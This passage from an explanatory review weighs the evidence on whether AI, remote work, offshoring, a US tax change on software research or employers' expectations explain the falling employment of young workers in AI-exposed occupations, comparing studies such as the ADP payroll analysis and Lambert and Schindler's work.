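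The most direct evidence for the mechanism comes from software engineers at one large company. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, 2026) reports that engineers who sat near their teammates received more feedback, especially if they were young. The company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed and went back to hiring them when the offices reopened, except for teams spread over several locations. Higher interest rates or an AI tool available to the whole company would not easily explain that exception.

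Emanuel and two co-authors also used the CPS to estimate the national effect. Unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25, while unemployment among older graduates fell slightly. The increase was concentrated in occupations that people can do remotely, and the difference remained when the researchers held AI exposure constant. They attribute 64% of the rise among young graduates, or roughly 0.4 percentage points, to remote work. This rough estimate assumes that nothing else affected young people in remote-capable jobs differently. It also does not explain why young people without degrees, who can rarely work from home, have fared worse too.

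In the ADP study, by contrast, controlling for the remote-work measure that Lambert and Schindler supplied changed the gap only from −17.9 to −15.2 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that more exposed occupations did worse both among jobs that people can do from home and among jobs that they cannot. The second group includes bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists, whose employers mostly need them on site. When the team copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of hires going to young workers.

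The two teams disagree mainly because their data differ. Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and defined juniors by their role and work history, while the ADP researchers used payroll records and defined them by age. Most of the ADP results also concern how many young people are employed, not their share of hires. If employers used to recruit 100 receptionists a year, 80 of them juniors, and now recruit 50, 40 of them juniors, the number of juniors hired has halved but their share is still 80%. Juniors' share of hires therefore won't show the effect of AI if it reduces hiring by the same proportion at every level in an occupation.

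Measurement error could also make remote work look more important than AI in a regression that includes both. The remote-work measure records what employers actually offered in 2021–22, whereas the AI rating estimates what a language model might be able to do. When two causes overlap, a regression tends to attribute the effects of both to the one measured more accurately. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and concluded that the errors in the AI rating would have to be implausibly large to produce their result. However, the simulations assume random errors, and systematic errors in the ratings for certain kinds of work could distort the result in other ways.

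In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming argues that remote work and AI are not competing explanations, because remote work came first and made AI more useful. Firms working remotely moved conversations and decisions into shared documents, support tickets and chat threads, which software can read. Firms that adopted remote-work technology during the pandemic were later more likely to invest in AI. If remote work led to AI adoption in this way, controlling for remote work removes part of AI's effect, just as controlling for education might.

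### Offshoring, taxes and older software

**Offshoring.** Employers that have learned to manage staff remotely may find it easier to hire abroad. This would reduce US employment in much the same office jobs that score high for AI exposure. Offshoring is unlikely to explain the losses among tellers and receptionists, who mostly work in person. To explain the pattern by age, it would also need to have affected beginners far more than their older colleagues, whose employment in exposed occupations held up. Offshoring remains a serious possibility for call centres and programming, but none of these studies measures jobs moving abroad.

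**Taxes on software research.** From the 2022 tax year, US firms had to spread the cost of domestic research, including software developers' salaries, over five years instead of deducting it at once. A firm that earned $1 million and spent it all on developers previously had no taxable profit. Under the new rule, it could deduct at most $200,000 in the first year, leaving at least $800,000 in taxable profit. Frank and colleagues list this as a possible cause of the early decline but know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on employment. The ADP gap remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, so the tax change is at most a partial explanation.

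Conventional software had been taking over clerical tasks for decades, which probably explains some of the slow growth in exposed occupations before 2020. It is a less convincing explanation for a decline that grew after 2022 and affects the youngest workers most, unless firms began adopting it much faster. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes computer code, became publicly available in June 2022. It might have affected programmers shortly before ChatGPT did, but unemployment risk was also rising in office support, architecture and engineering, and law.

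### Employers' expectations

AI could affect employment before firms have a working system. A manager who expects software to do an analyst's work in two years may decide not to train a new analyst now. ChatGPT's release made many more people aware of what AI might do, so expectations could have changed hiring within weeks, even though firms took much longer to install the tools. This would answer Iscenko and Curto Millet's objection that the decline in early 2023 came too soon for AI to have caused it.

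Employers' expectations about AI are a much less plausible explanation for the fall in job advertisements from spring 2022, since few employers outside the technology industry were then planning around language models. The direct evidence that such expectations reduce hiring is also weak. In a randomised experiment cited by Frank and colleagues, employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities came to believe it could automate more white-collar work, but did not change their hiring plans to match. They expected higher productivity, new kinds of jobs and more training. Employers' survey answers may, however, differ from what they do when money is short.

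If expectations matter, there is no single date before which AI could not have had an effect. There is also no obvious date by which its effect should have appeared, because the technology keeps improving. The evaluator METR, cited by Frank and colleagues, estimates that the length of tasks leading models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and closer to every three months since 2024. Forked Lightning reports that only 5.4% of US firms had adopted AI by early 2024. Deming considers the May 2025 release of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a better starting point than the release of ChatGPT. But the shortfall among young workers in the ADP data was already 15% in July 2025, compared with 19% in June 2026, so a test starting in 2025 would leave most of it unexplained.

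Researchers can avoid choosing a date by comparing places or firms that use AI to different degrees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most, with the smallest decline in the states that use it least. However, states with heavy use may also have more technology firms, which had other reasons to cut hiring.

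Comparisons between firms give mixed results. The Federal Reserve Board note *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026) found that firms and industries that had adopted more AI did not advertise fewer jobs overall, though they could have advertised fewer in some occupations and more in others. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum found that, from 2023, junior employment at firms that advertised for people to introduce generative AI fell relative to other firms. Frank and colleagues note that total junior employment in the same data had stopped keeping pace with senior employment by mid-2022.

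Even these comparisons can mislead, because firms may change their hiring in anticipation of AI. A firm might stop recruiting junior analysts in 2024 because it plans to install an AI system in 2025. Researchers would normally take the fall in hiring as a sign of some other cause, because it came before the firm adopted AI.
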